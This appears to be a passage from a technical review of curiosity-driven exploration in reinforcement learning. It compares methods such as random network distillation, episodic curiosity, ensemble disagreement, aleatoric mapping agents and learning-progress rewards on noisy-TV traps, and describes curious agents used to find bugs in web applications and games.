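In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents rewarded by random network distillation often began to play with dangerous objects once they were collecting all the points they could get reliably. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. Unlike the agent with a forward model, the agents rewarded by random network distillation did not get stuck between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

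The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to get into. An agent can stand in a safe corner for hundreds of frames, but most attempts to get close to a skull end quickly. The network that learns to imitate the fixed one therefore has fewer examples of danger to learn from, and its errors in dangerous situations stay larger. A graph of the curiosity reward during one long episode fits this idea. The researchers matched eight of its spikes to narrow escapes from enemies and four to the loss of a life, so a close encounter could raise the curiosity reward whether or not the agent survived it.

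However, this explanation is incomplete, because the reward for jumping should fade as each jump over the skull gives the agent more experience of skulls. Perhaps it fades slowly because the skull and the character can be in many positions relative to each other. Measuring the reward over many jumps would help settle this, but the paper describes only what the researchers saw the agents do, not how often they did it.

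Of the cases without a noise source, this one comes closest to reward gaming. The reward was meant to get the agent into new rooms, but the agent kept repeating a few stunts in old ones. If the reward for the stunts was fading, the habit might only have been temporary. It apparently lost the agent few points, since it tended to start when there were no other points the agent had learned to get. In a robot that could damage itself, the same tendency to seek rare situations would matter more.

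### Scores below random play

In the August study, curious agents failed to beat random play in *Atlantis*, *Ice Hockey* and other games. In some, they even seemed to be minimising the score.

Burda and colleagues give two possible reasons. The score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or the agent may explore badly. Only the first is a mismatch between curiosity and the score, and the researchers don't say which reason applies to which game. *Ice Hockey* could well be a mismatch, because conceding a goal lowers the score but a curious agent has no reason to prefer scoring to conceding.

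Curiosity can also conflict with the score in a game where it mostly helps. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six locked doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The last room is behind two of the doors, so the player must leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them earns immediate points. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to make up for losing those points, and their agent rarely stumbled on the right plan.

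### Curiosity as a way to find bugs

The Pong story has encouraged the idea that curious agents break their environments. Software testers want curious agents to do this, and their experiments provide much better evidence than a single game of Pong.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Web Testing Using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, built a program called WebExplor that explores a website by clicking and typing. Each action takes it from one state of the site to another, and it earns a reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has made that transition. An error message earns nothing extra. The researchers gave WebExplor and several other tools 30 minutes on each of six open-source web applications and repeated every test 15 times. WebExplor found an average of 6.5 different failures per application. Random clicking found 1.4, and the best of the other tools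 found 2.7.

WebExplor also found 12 previously unknown failures in a commercial application, whose developers confirmed and fixed them. One of the failures exposed the server's folder structure. On the 50 most popular websites, WebExplor found 3,466 errors, though these include minor faults such as files that did not load. These results are not due to the reward alone, because WebExplor also keeps a map of the site and uses it to return to rarely used transitions when it gets stuck.

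At the game company Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) tried a similar method in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, releasing 320 agents on a map 500 metres square. An agent earned a reward of 0.5 for reaching a spot more than five metres from any earlier one, and the reward for each spot fell to zero over 500 visits. The agents covered 90% of the map in about a day, while agents that moved at random reached only the easy parts. The researchers had planted some faults, such as a wall that the agents could walk through, but the agents found others that nobody had planned. In one place they got stuck in a gap between two objects until the game's physics engine threw them into the sky and off the map.

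In *CCPT*, a follow-up from the same company, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) counted the faults. They rewarded agents for reaching a goal area and added a reward for curiosity, for imitating a human player, or for both. Their own method changed the balance between curiosity and imitation from one episode to the next. The last column of the table shows how many faults the system automatically picked out for the designers.

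| Added reward | States visited (millions) | Faults found | Faults picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Changing mix | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Curiosity made a large difference, but the agents that covered the most ground did not find the most faults. One agent trained with the changing mix used a glitch that allowed endless jumps to get over a wall and into the goal area. The researchers stress that it had learned to exploit the glitch and was not triggering it at random. This is the clearest case of deliberate use of a fault, but the agent earned 10 points for every step it spent in the goal area, so curiosity was not its only incentive to get over the wall.

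Curiosity can also help choose tests for another program. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) used random network distillation to pick unfamiliar starting conditions for programs that steer cars, aircraft and robots. In 12 hours, their method found an average of 658 situations where a simulated walking robot fell over, compared with 126 and 281 for two earlier methods. But in a task where several agents had to avoid one another, it found 85 collisions, while one of the earlier methods found about 185. The method also favored situations where the tested program was already performing badly, so the counts do not isolate the effect of curiosity.

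*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) includes curiosity among the reward designs in use. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025), Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues paired a curious agent with a second one that only watches and shares what it sees. They measured how much of a game the pair covered but did not count the faults it found.

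Agents can exploit a fault without curiosity. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The agents found six weaknesses that human testers had also found, but 20 ordinary training runs produced only two kinds of shot. To get more variety, the researchers trained agents one after another and gave each new one no reward for shots that resembled those of its predecessors. An agent rewarded for scoring can stay with the first trick that works, and it took a rule favoring novelty to find others.

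There is good evidence that rewarding novelty helps to uncover faults, mainly because it takes agents to places and sequences of actions that random play rarely reaches. The evidence that curious agents seek out breakdowns is weak. None of these testing programs was rewarded for damage itself, and a count-based reward for a fault runs out once the agent has triggered it often enough. A prediction-error reward could give the agent a lasting reason to cause a fault again if the fault produced endless unpredictable pictures, as the flashing colours in Pong may have done. None of these studies tested whether an agent would learn to do this.

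## Filtering out the noise

A prediction-error reward includes both errors that learning would remove and errors that it would not. Many researchers have kept surprise or novelty as the reward and tried to remove the second kind. Most of their fixes work against some noise, but the hardest case is usually a screen that never shows the same picture twice.

### Features that leave out the scenery

With inverse-dynamics features, the forward model receives the features of the current observation together with the action, and the reward is its error in predicting the next features:

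r = ‖φ(x′) − f(φ(x), a)‖²

Training pushes φ to encode whatever helps identify the agent's action, so φ can leave out leaves moving in a breeze but not a screen the agent controls. For example, if a button switches a TV among 30 pictures at random, φ can reveal a button press only by giving different pictures different features. The forward model cannot predict which picture's features will come next.

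Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents a button that replaced a whole frame of *Super Mario Bros.* with a random photograph. The features φ could have filtered out the noise by encoding only that the frame was a photograph, which is perfectly predictable from the button press, but the agents still did badly. This is probably because the inverse-dynamics task favors useful details but does nothing to remove useless ones, so φ can still encode much of the photograph.

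### Predicting a fixed function of the present

Random network distillation doesn't ask the agent to predict the future at all. Burda and colleagues gave a network random weights and froze it. This target network turns each observation x′ into a list of numbers, f(x′). A second network, the predictor, sees the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The reward is the predictor's error:

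r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The error measures novelty because networks usually do better on inputs that resemble their training examples. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by training predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying that digit's share while keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of that digit a predictor was trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. The experiment also answers the objection that a good enough training algorithm might copy the target network perfectly, leaving no error even on unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary training did not generalise that far.

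Burda and colleagues argue that the method removes two of the four sources of prediction error they identify. The target network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the right answer isn't random. The predictor can also be designed to be capable of representing the target exactly, which rules out error from a model that is too weak. At the edge of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent still can't predict whether its next step will take it across, but it has seen both rooms many times, so neither outcome earns much reward.

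The results in that game were the best at the time. The strongest agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents trained with 1,024 parallel copies of the game averaged 10,070 points. In a longer experiment with 32 copies, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once.

However, the argument about chance applies to one picture at a time. Suppose a picture earns 1 the first time the agent sees it and 90% of the previous reward each time after that, like the corridor in the earlier example. Each picture can yield 10 in total, so a TV with 3 pictures can yield 30 and one with 30 pictures can yield 300. But a TV that always shows something new yields 1 per step forever, unless the predictor generalises from the old pictures to the new ones.

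*Curiosity-Critic* tests this directly in a grid where half of the cells show fixed patterns and the other half show new random pixels on every visit. One agent's networks received the row and column of its cell, while the other's received the 200 pixels on display.

| What the networks received | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column | 52.8% | 2.220 |
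| Pixels | 1.3% | 6.842 |

With pixels as input, random network distillation failed almost as badly as the plain prediction-error reward. With the position as input, there were only 900 cells to learn, and the reward faded in all of them, much as a reward based on visit counts would. That agent did slightly better than random movement, but it still spent nearly half its time among the noise, because it got the same reward for a new cell whether or not there was anything to learn there. The experimenters had also done the filtering themselves by giving the agent a noise-free description of its position, which a robot with a camera doesn't have to begin with.

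The random pixels might eventually have stopped producing a large curiosity reward. The target network is a fixed function and the predictor had the same design, so with enough examples the predictor could in principle have learned to match the target on any pattern. A run of 35,000 steps was too short for that. The problem may be that the predictor learns too slowly, but eventual learning is of little help to an agent that spends its whole training run in front of a screen.

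How often noise appears also affects how well an agent explores. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) put agents in a small maze with four movable blocks and counted how many blocks they got past in 500 steps. The agents saw only the 5 × 5 squares around them and received no reward except curiosity. When the blocks moved at random, an agent using random network distillation still explored the whole maze. It did worse when a layer of random pixels appeared on a quarter of the frames, and much worse when the layer appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The researchers point out that the agent was sure to see a clean frame three times out of four in the first pixel test, but had no such guarantee when its own actions controlled the noise.

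### Rewarding only what is far from memory

Savinov and colleagues designed their method, episodic curiosity, to treat an observation as new only if it takes many steps to reach from anything the agent remembers. A different TV channel should therefore not count as new, because the agent can reach it in a few steps.

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. A reachability network compares the current observation with each one in memory and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is high if it judges that one can be reached from the other within k steps. The method combines these numbers into a single score, C. The highest number would be the natural choice, but one mistaken comparison could then decide the result, so the researchers use the 90th percentile. The reward is

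b = α(β − C)

where α sets the size of the reward and β decides where it changes sign. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a place that seems far from memory, with C = 0.1, earns 0.4. A familiar place with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.4, so running in circles is worse than useless. If the agent can end an episode early, such negative rewards could teach it to do so, and the researchers then prefer β = 1, which never gives a negative reward.

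After computing the reward, the method adds the observation to memory only if the reward exceeds a threshold. Without the threshold, the previous observation would always be in memory, one step away, so nothing would ever count as new. When the memory is full, each new entry replaces a random old one.

The reachability network learns from pairs of observations the agent has made, where pairs at most k steps apart count as "near" and pairs much further apart count as "far". It never has to predict what an action will do. An earlier agent, which used inverse-dynamics features, got stuck firing at a wall. Here that earns little reward, because each new view is only one step from the last. In mazes without any other reward, the agent covered at least four times as much ground as the earlier one, and it reached the goal at least twice as often when the goal was very hard to reach.

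Savinov and Lillicrap explain why a TV with a limited number of channels should lose its appeal to the agent. After enough presses of the remote, every show is in memory, so the random order no longer matters. The agent's memory is cleared at the end of each episode, which makes the channels new again, but a few channels can't take up much of an episode.

This argument doesn't cover a TV that never repeats itself. In that case, the reward depends on how the reachability network scores pictures it hasn't seen. If the TV fills only part of the view, the network can learn to judge distance from the walls around it. If the noise replaces the whole view, the network can't tell whether two random pictures come from moments one step apart or a thousand. When "near" and "far" are equally common among such pairs in training, the network's best output is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the reward is then zero,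 but with β = 1 it is α/2 at every press of the remote. The choice of β, made for a different reason, could therefore determine whether the agent gets stuck watching the noise.

### Letting several models disagree

Another repair is to train several forward models at once and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Deepak Pathak and two colleagues introduced this version of curiosity, ensemble disagreement, in 2019. If there are N models and f̄ is the average of their predictions, the reward is

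r = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a))²

The formula doesn't include what happens next. If a screen turns black or white at random, every model should end up predicting 1/2. The models will all be wrong each time, but their predictions will match, so the reward goes to zero. The same holds for a lamp whose rule is too complicated for the models to learn, if they all settle on the same wrong answer. Of the three parts of the error described earlier (noise, bias and variance), disagreement is meant to reward only the variance.

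The models' predictions of noise take time to converge, however. If each model learned the average of a random pixel from its own n observations, the models' estimates would have a variance of 0.25/n. Summed over a screen of 200 such pixels, the variance would be 50/n. After 100 visits it would still be 0.5, twice the plain prediction-error reward for a single random pixel.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the method's success depended on the kind of noise. In a test where the models learned a function of a single number, their disagreement faded both where the function was a smooth wave and where it was pure noise. In MiniGrid, where the noise was part of a small array of numbers, the agent explored as well as it did without the TV. But in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the noise consisted of photographs, disagreement did not reliably protect the agent. In *Super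 Mario Bros.*, the agent did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs.

The researchers suggest that the method fails when the trap contains many new states. This makes sense because, after one press of the remote, the agent's current observation is a random picture, and the models must predict the next observation from a picture that none of them has been trained on. Their predictions can then differ for the same reason they differ in an unexplored room.

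Random network distillation shares this weakness. Burda and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, its prediction error estimates how much an ensemble would disagree if all its members had learned to output zero. Real ensembles take more compute to train, and Jarrett and colleagues note that their models often converge on the same outputs too early. The agent then loses interest in things it has not yet learned.

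### Subtracting the expected noise

A forward model can also learn to predict how wrong it will be. In the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, called aleatoric mapping agents, one network has two sets of outputs. For each number in the next observation, it gives a best guess and a variance, which is its estimate of how widely the true value will scatter around the guess. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the reward as

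r = mean of (squared error − η × predicted variance)

where the mean runs over all the numbers in the observation and η sets how much to subtract. If the true value scatters exactly as widely as the network expects and η is 1, the two terms cancel on average and the noise earns nothing.

Nobody tells the network what the variance is. It learns by minimising

squared error / σ² + λ log σ²

where σ² is the predicted variance. A large σ² makes the first term small, and the second term stops the network from simply claiming that everything is uncertain. Write E for the average squared error in some situation. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

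σ² = E/λ

With λ = 1, the predicted variance matches the average squared error. A smaller λ makes the network predict more variance than there is, and a larger one makes it predict less. Once the network has learned everything it can, E is just the variance V of the noise, and the average reward for watching it is

V − ηV/λ = V(1 − η/λ)

The method passed its first test, on the pairs of handwritten digits described earlier. The network with two sets of outputs learned to predict a high variance after a 1, where the next digit was random, and the rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. Hou, An and Du (2025) repeated the test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and found that both rewards reached zero, but only after about 400 training steps. They concluded that an agent would have preferred the random digits until then, because the rewards differed.

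Agents using the method were almost unaffected by the TV in MiniGrid. With the TV present in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they did much better than any of the alternatives the researchers tried. Without the TV, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better, so the protection, or at least the method's reliance on pixel predictions, hurt performance there.

The researchers also varied η and λ, which shows what happens when the subtraction is wrong. In the table, the third column gives 1 − η/λ, the share of the noise that the agent should still receive as reward according to the formula above. The last two columns give the number of new states visited in MiniGrid and the distance covered in *Super Mario Bros.*

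| Game | η and λ | Noise left in the reward | Without TV | With TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 2 and 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| | 1 and 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| | 0.5 and 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| | 1 and 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| | 1 and 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 2 and 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| | 2 and 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| | 1 and 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
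| | 2 and 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the formula works well. The two settings that leave some noise in the reward are the two that did worst with the TV. In MiniGrid, η = λ = 1 should have cancelled the noise exactly, yet the agent found only 5 new states. The network must have predicted too little variance. The researchers put this down to MiniGrid's observations, which are mostly empty, and got around it with a small λ that exaggerates the variance. (They also replaced negative rewards with zero in that game, so the agent was not punished for the exaggeration.)

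Predicting too much variance is also a problem, because σ² follows the current error whatever its cause. Early in training, E includes everything the network has not learned yet. If the variance outputs match the errors before the guesses improve, the agent gets no reward for a room it could learn, just as it gets none for static. This might be why the setting that subtracted least in *Super Mario Bros.* got furthest without the TV, though there is only one figure per setting and the setting that subtracted second least did poorly.

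Variance estimates are also least reliable in places unlike those the network has trained on, as the researchers acknowledge, and a curious agent should be visiting those places. An estimate that is too low does little harm, because it draws the agent in and more experience corrects it, but one that is too high may keep the agent away and so never be corrected. The researchers think some randomness in the agent's choices helps prevent this in practice.

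The method also stopped agents in *Bank Heist* from endlessly driving the car in and out of the maze. Adding the variance estimate to inverse-dynamics features was enough to break this loop. An agent that predicted pixels with a variance estimate avoided the police by robbing no banks, which let it explore for very long episodes. Four of five such runs explored well or extremely well, and the fifth almost stopped exploring.

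### Understanding the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues use an example to separate two kinds of ignorance. Someone bets that a die will land on 6, the die rolls out of sight, and the bet loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss. But a person who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which fully explains the loss. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't make that inference and could still learn from another bet.

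Their method therefore measures how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it. A network called the generator takes the observation x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a list of numbers z, the hindsight representation. The forward model then tries to reconstruct x′ from x, a and z. If z contains the result of the coin flip, the model can reconstruct a random black or white screen exactly, so the screen earns no reward.

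There is an easy way to cheat. The generator could copy the whole outcome into z, and the model would then reconstruct everything perfectly, including rooms the agent has never seen. To prevent this, the method requires z to be independent of x and a. The picture of a room depends on where the agent is and which way it goes, so z may not contain it, whereas a fair coin falls the same way wherever the agent stands. The reward has one term for each requirement:

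r = w‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

The first term is the reconstruction error, weighted by w. The second is zero if z is just as likely in this situation as in general, and positive if it is more likely here. The agent cannot compute this second term directly, so another network, the critic, receives the z from a given situation mixed with others from different moments. If the critic can pick out the right one, z contains information about the situation that it shouldn't.

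All the networks except the critic are trained to minimize this reward, while the policy is trained to reach places where it is still large. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if w is large enough, the average reward is never smaller than the remaining distance between the agent's model and the real world. They also prove that the average reward falls to zero once the networks are optimal, provided they can represent the world exactly. The plain prediction-error reward is also never smaller than that distance, but in noisy places it always stays larger.

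The researchers added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error agent that learns its own features, and compared the two agents in the maze with the blocks. Without noise, both got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore barely got past the first two. When it could switch on random pixels by doing nothing, it did so endlessly. In every noisy version, the agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise, although random pixels that came and went by themselves slowed it down at first. Each result comes from three runs.

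In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore without the game score made no progress, while the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, there was no noise to remove and the two agents did equally well. Hindsight also helped in most of the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, though with only one run per game.

Their result for *Bank Heist* is harder to interpret. The agent with hindsight scored far more than BYOL-Explore, and the researchers treat the score as a sign of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found in 2021 that an agent caught in the loop can earn a high score, because banks sometimes reappear on top of its car. The share of the maze that agent covered fell sharply as its score rose.

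None of these tests found a kind of noise that defeats hindsight, but the conditions of the proof suggest where one might be found. If the noise is too complicated for z to hold, some of it will remain in the reconstruction error, and the agent will keep getting rewarded for it. If the critic is too weak to detect that z contains parts of the predictable picture, the reward will disappear before the agent has learned those parts.

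### The same noise for several methods

These methods are hard to compare because most researchers test their own method on noise they chose themselves. Hou and colleagues ran several of them on one task, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agents had an extra control that, whenever it was set above zero, froze the car and gave the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 boxes and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over five runs. Two of the methods, EDT and EME, were developed after episodic curiosity and, like it, reward distance between observations.

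| Method | Without noise | With noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agents | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics features went from nearly the best to the worst, as expected when the agent itself switches on the noise. The poor result for aleatoric mapping agents is more surprising after their success in MiniGrid and *Super Mario Bros.* They did badly even without noise, so the settings may not have suited the task, and Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The losses also overstate the attraction of the noise. The car can't move while it is frozen, and an agent that used the extra control at random would probably waste about half its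 steps. The comparison includes no agent without curiosity, which would show how much coverage is lost through random use of the control alone.

Hou and colleagues did not test hindsight, the method with the best record, so all the evidence for it comes from the people who designed it. The table below gives the results for all six repairs, with random network distillation split by the input its networks receive. "Held" means the agent kept exploring about as well as before, and "untested" means none of these studies tried the combination.

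| Method | Passive noise | Action-dependent noise | Endless new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics features | Should ignore it, but constant static lowered scores in mazes | Failed in mazes and video games | Failed in the car task |
| Random network distillation on the screen | Held against moving blocks, did worse with random pixels | Failed in MiniGrid and two video games | Failed in the grid world |
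| Random network distillation on the position | Escaped capture in the grid world, but did not avoid the noise | Untested | Escaped capture in the grid world, but did not avoid the noise |
| Episodic memory | EDT explored less of a 3D maze | A limited set of pictures should soon stop earning reward | EDT and EME lost 35% and 64% of their coverage in the car task |
| Ensemble disagreement | Reward faded in a test with a single number | Held in MiniGrid, unreliable in two video games | Failed in *Super Mario Bros.* |
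| Aleatoric mapping agents | Reward faded in the digit test | Held in MiniGrid and two video games with the right settings | Held in *Super Mario Bros.*, lost 60% of coverage in the car task |
| Curiosity in hindsight | Held in a small maze | Held in a small maze | Held in a small maze |

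## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal rewards the agent for getting better at predicting, instead of filtering noise out of a surprise reward. An agent watching a coin-flip screen can learn that black and white are equally likely and that nothing helps to predict the next flip. After that, its predictions cannot improve, so it gets no more reward, even though every flip is still unpredictable.

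### Three measures of learning

Learning progress is the drop in the agent's prediction error over time:

r = e(old model) − e(new model)

If the forward model predicts f for the coin-flip screen, with black as 0 and white as 1, its average squared error is 0.25 + (f − 0.5)². A model that starts by predicting black (f = 0) has an error of 0.5, and the lowest it can reach is 0.25. The screen can therefore yield a total progress reward of 0.25, however long the agent watches. In the corridor from the earlier example, the error starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each visit, so the progress rewards are 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, and they add up to 1, four times the total from the screen.

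Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. If the agent gives model m the probability p(m) before and p′(m) after, the reward is

r = Σ p′(m) log₂ [p′(m) / p(m)]

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the screen is random and that it is always white. The first flip is white, which raises the probability of "always white" from 1/2 to 2/3 and gives the agent a reward of 0.08 bits. The second flip is black, which rules out "always white" and gives a reward of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The agent is now certain that the screen is random, so later flips don't change its beliefs and its reward stays at zero.

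Compression progress, as Schmidhuber defines it, is the number of bits the agent saves when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed:

r = L(old description) − L(new description)

The length L includes both the bits of the model and the bits needed to reconstruct the observations using it. A plain record of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits. If the screen alternated between black and white, a program of perhaps 50 bits could replace the record, and the agent would earn a one-time reward of 950 for discovering it. Random flips almost never have such a program, because short programs are so scarce that fewer than one in 1,024 sequences has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence itself. Schmidhuber concludes that a screen full of white noise is as boring as a dark room, because neither allows any further compression.

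The three measures overlap, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, stress that none fully includes another. Information gain needs a set of candidate models with probabilities, and an agent cannot gain information about a model outside that set. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random to a simple statistical learner, so that agent would soon stop earning reward. An agent that searches through programs could find the short program that computes all the digits, and would save a huge number of bits.

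Learning progress is the easiest measure to compute because it needs only an error score, but it ignores the size of the model. A large network can memorise 1,000 coin flips, which reduces its error on those flips from 0.25 to zero. This counts as learning progress but not as compression progress, because the network needs about 1,000 bits to store the flips.

### Why progress is hard to measure

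The size of the improvement depends on which observations the agent uses to compare the two models. The choice that requires the least computation is the observation on which the model has just trained. Suppose the forward model already makes the best possible guess for the coin-flip screen, 0.5, and each training step moves the guess a tenth of the way toward the latest flip. After a white flip the guess is 0.55, and its squared error on that flip has dropped from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent earns 0.0475. If the next flip is black, the guess moves to 0.495, the squared error on that flip drops from 0.3025 to 0.245, and the agent earns 0.0575. The agent can keep earning rewards this way forever, even though the first step made the model slightly worse by raising its average squared error over future flips from 0.25 to 0.2525.

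Schmidhuber's framework avoids this mistake by testing the old and the new compressor on the agent's entire history, which takes a lot of computation. An agent that tests its model on all past observations after each of 35,000 steps needs more than 600 million tests. The tests may also take so long that the reward arrives many steps after the action that led to the discovery, and the training algorithm then has to work out which action to credit.

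All three measures also come too late to guide a choice directly. The agent knows how much it has learned from a room only after spending time there, so it has to predict its progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why this is difficult. The correct prediction keeps changing, because a room has less left to teach as the agent learns it. Measuring the true progress for even one example may take a full round of training. And when a model trains on a large batch of observations, it is hard to tell which ones caused the improvement.

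### Predicting the old model's error

In their comparison of noise repairs, Hou and colleagues were promoting a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. It gives the agent an error network alongside the forward model. The error network receives the same observation and action as the forward model but predicts only one number, the error that the forward model would have made before its latest update.

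At every step, the agent acts, sees the result and computes

ε = log(mean squared error of the forward model)

It stores the observation in a memory and ε in a queue of fixed length. Its reward is

r = g − ε

where g is the error network's prediction. After every N steps, both networks train. The forward model learns from the stored observations, while the error network learns from the queue, which contains only errors made before this update. The error network therefore always lags one version behind the forward model. Until the queue fills up for the first time, the agent gets no curiosity reward.

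On the coin-flip screen, a trained forward model always has a squared error of 0.25. The error network learns to predict log 0.25, so the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. If an update halves the error in a corridor, the reward there is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one. The reward therefore stays constant as long as each update shrinks the error by the same percentage, and it fades only if learning slows down.

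Keeping a copy of the old forward model and testing it on the new observation would be simpler, but Hou and colleagues prove that a reward based on a single old model can be negative even when the agent has gained information. They also prove, under some assumptions, that if the reward uses the average error of all the models the agent considered possible, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero and otherwise at least a fixed fraction of the gain. This lower bound is not enough to make the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they call it, because a small gain could still earn a large reward. The error network also averages over past observations instead of possible models, so the proof applies only loosely in practice.

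In the handwritten-digit test, the method gave similar rewards for the learnable and the random pairs from the start. Both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps, much sooner than with aleatoric mapping agents.

The researchers then let agents explore a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, with curiosity as their only reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, whenever an agent chose to do nothing, its view turned into a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method. Without noise, they visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by agents using EDT, a memory-based method.

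In the car task, the agents covered 76.5% of the positions and speeds without noise and 67.0% with it, a relative drop of 12.4%, which was the smallest of any method. Ensemble disagreement, the best of the other methods, covered much more than these agents without noise and only six percentage points less with it. The agents' lead in the noisy version could be due to chance, because each method had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

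For the Atari tests, the agents also received the game score, and the researchers added two idle actions that could bring up a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of six comparisons. With the photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, another memory-based method, had the highest score in *Space Invaders* without photographs but lost its entire score when they were added.

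In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent started scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. The curiosity reward had been fading but rose sharply when the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen. The formula does not guarantee such a jump. In a new place, the forward model has had no chance to improve, and the error network's predictions are based only on experience elsewhere. If it predicts an error of 0.2 and the actual error is 0.4, the agent is penalized 0.69 for going in. Rewarding learning progress gives the agent a good reason to stay in a new place, but it may need another incentive to go there the first time.

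### Estimating the error that will remain

An agent's reward can also be based on how its current error compares with the error it expects to remain after training. *Curiosity-Critic* derives this reward from an ideal one that measures, after every update, how much the agent's model has improved in total on everything the agent has seen.

If the model's error on a single past visit goes from 5 to 4, then 6, then 2 during training, the improvements are 1, −2 and 4. They add up to 3, the first error minus the last, because the values in between cancel out. Without discounting, the ideal reward over a whole run is therefore the sum, over all visits, of the model's error at the time of the visit minus the finished model's error on that same visit. The agent no longer has to test its model on its whole history, but it must know the final errors in advance.

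A small network called the critic estimates that error, and the reward becomes

r = current error − critic's estimate

After each training step, the critic learns to predict the error that the forward model still makes in the agent's current situation. This should be easier than the forward model's task, because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict. If the critic's estimate were always zero, the formula would give the ordinary prediction-error reward. If it were the error after one training step on the latest observation, the formula would give the flawed kind of learning progress from the coin-flip example.

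The test of this reward used the 30 × 30 grid in which prediction error drove the agent into the noisy half. Every method used the same forward model, which predicted the 200 pixels of the agent's cell from its row and column. In the learnable half, the patterns of neighbouring cells were shifted copies of each other, so experience in one cell could help the model predict the next. The agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time and otherwise chose the neighbouring cell with the highest average reward so far. The last column of the table gives the average error in the learnable half, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

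| Reward | Late steps in the learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.348 ± 0.377 |
| Prediction error | About 0% | 7.114 ± 0.147 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.939 ± 0.398 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.588 ± 0.794 |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 1.3% | 6.842 ± 0.212 |
| Random network distillation on position | 52.8% | 2.220 ± 0.109 |
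| Critic with a separate entry for each cell | 32.0% | 1.912 ± 0.070 |
| Critic with a neural network | 70.9% | 1.858 ± 0.080 |
| True noise level given in advance | 95.3% | 1.736 ± 0.063 |

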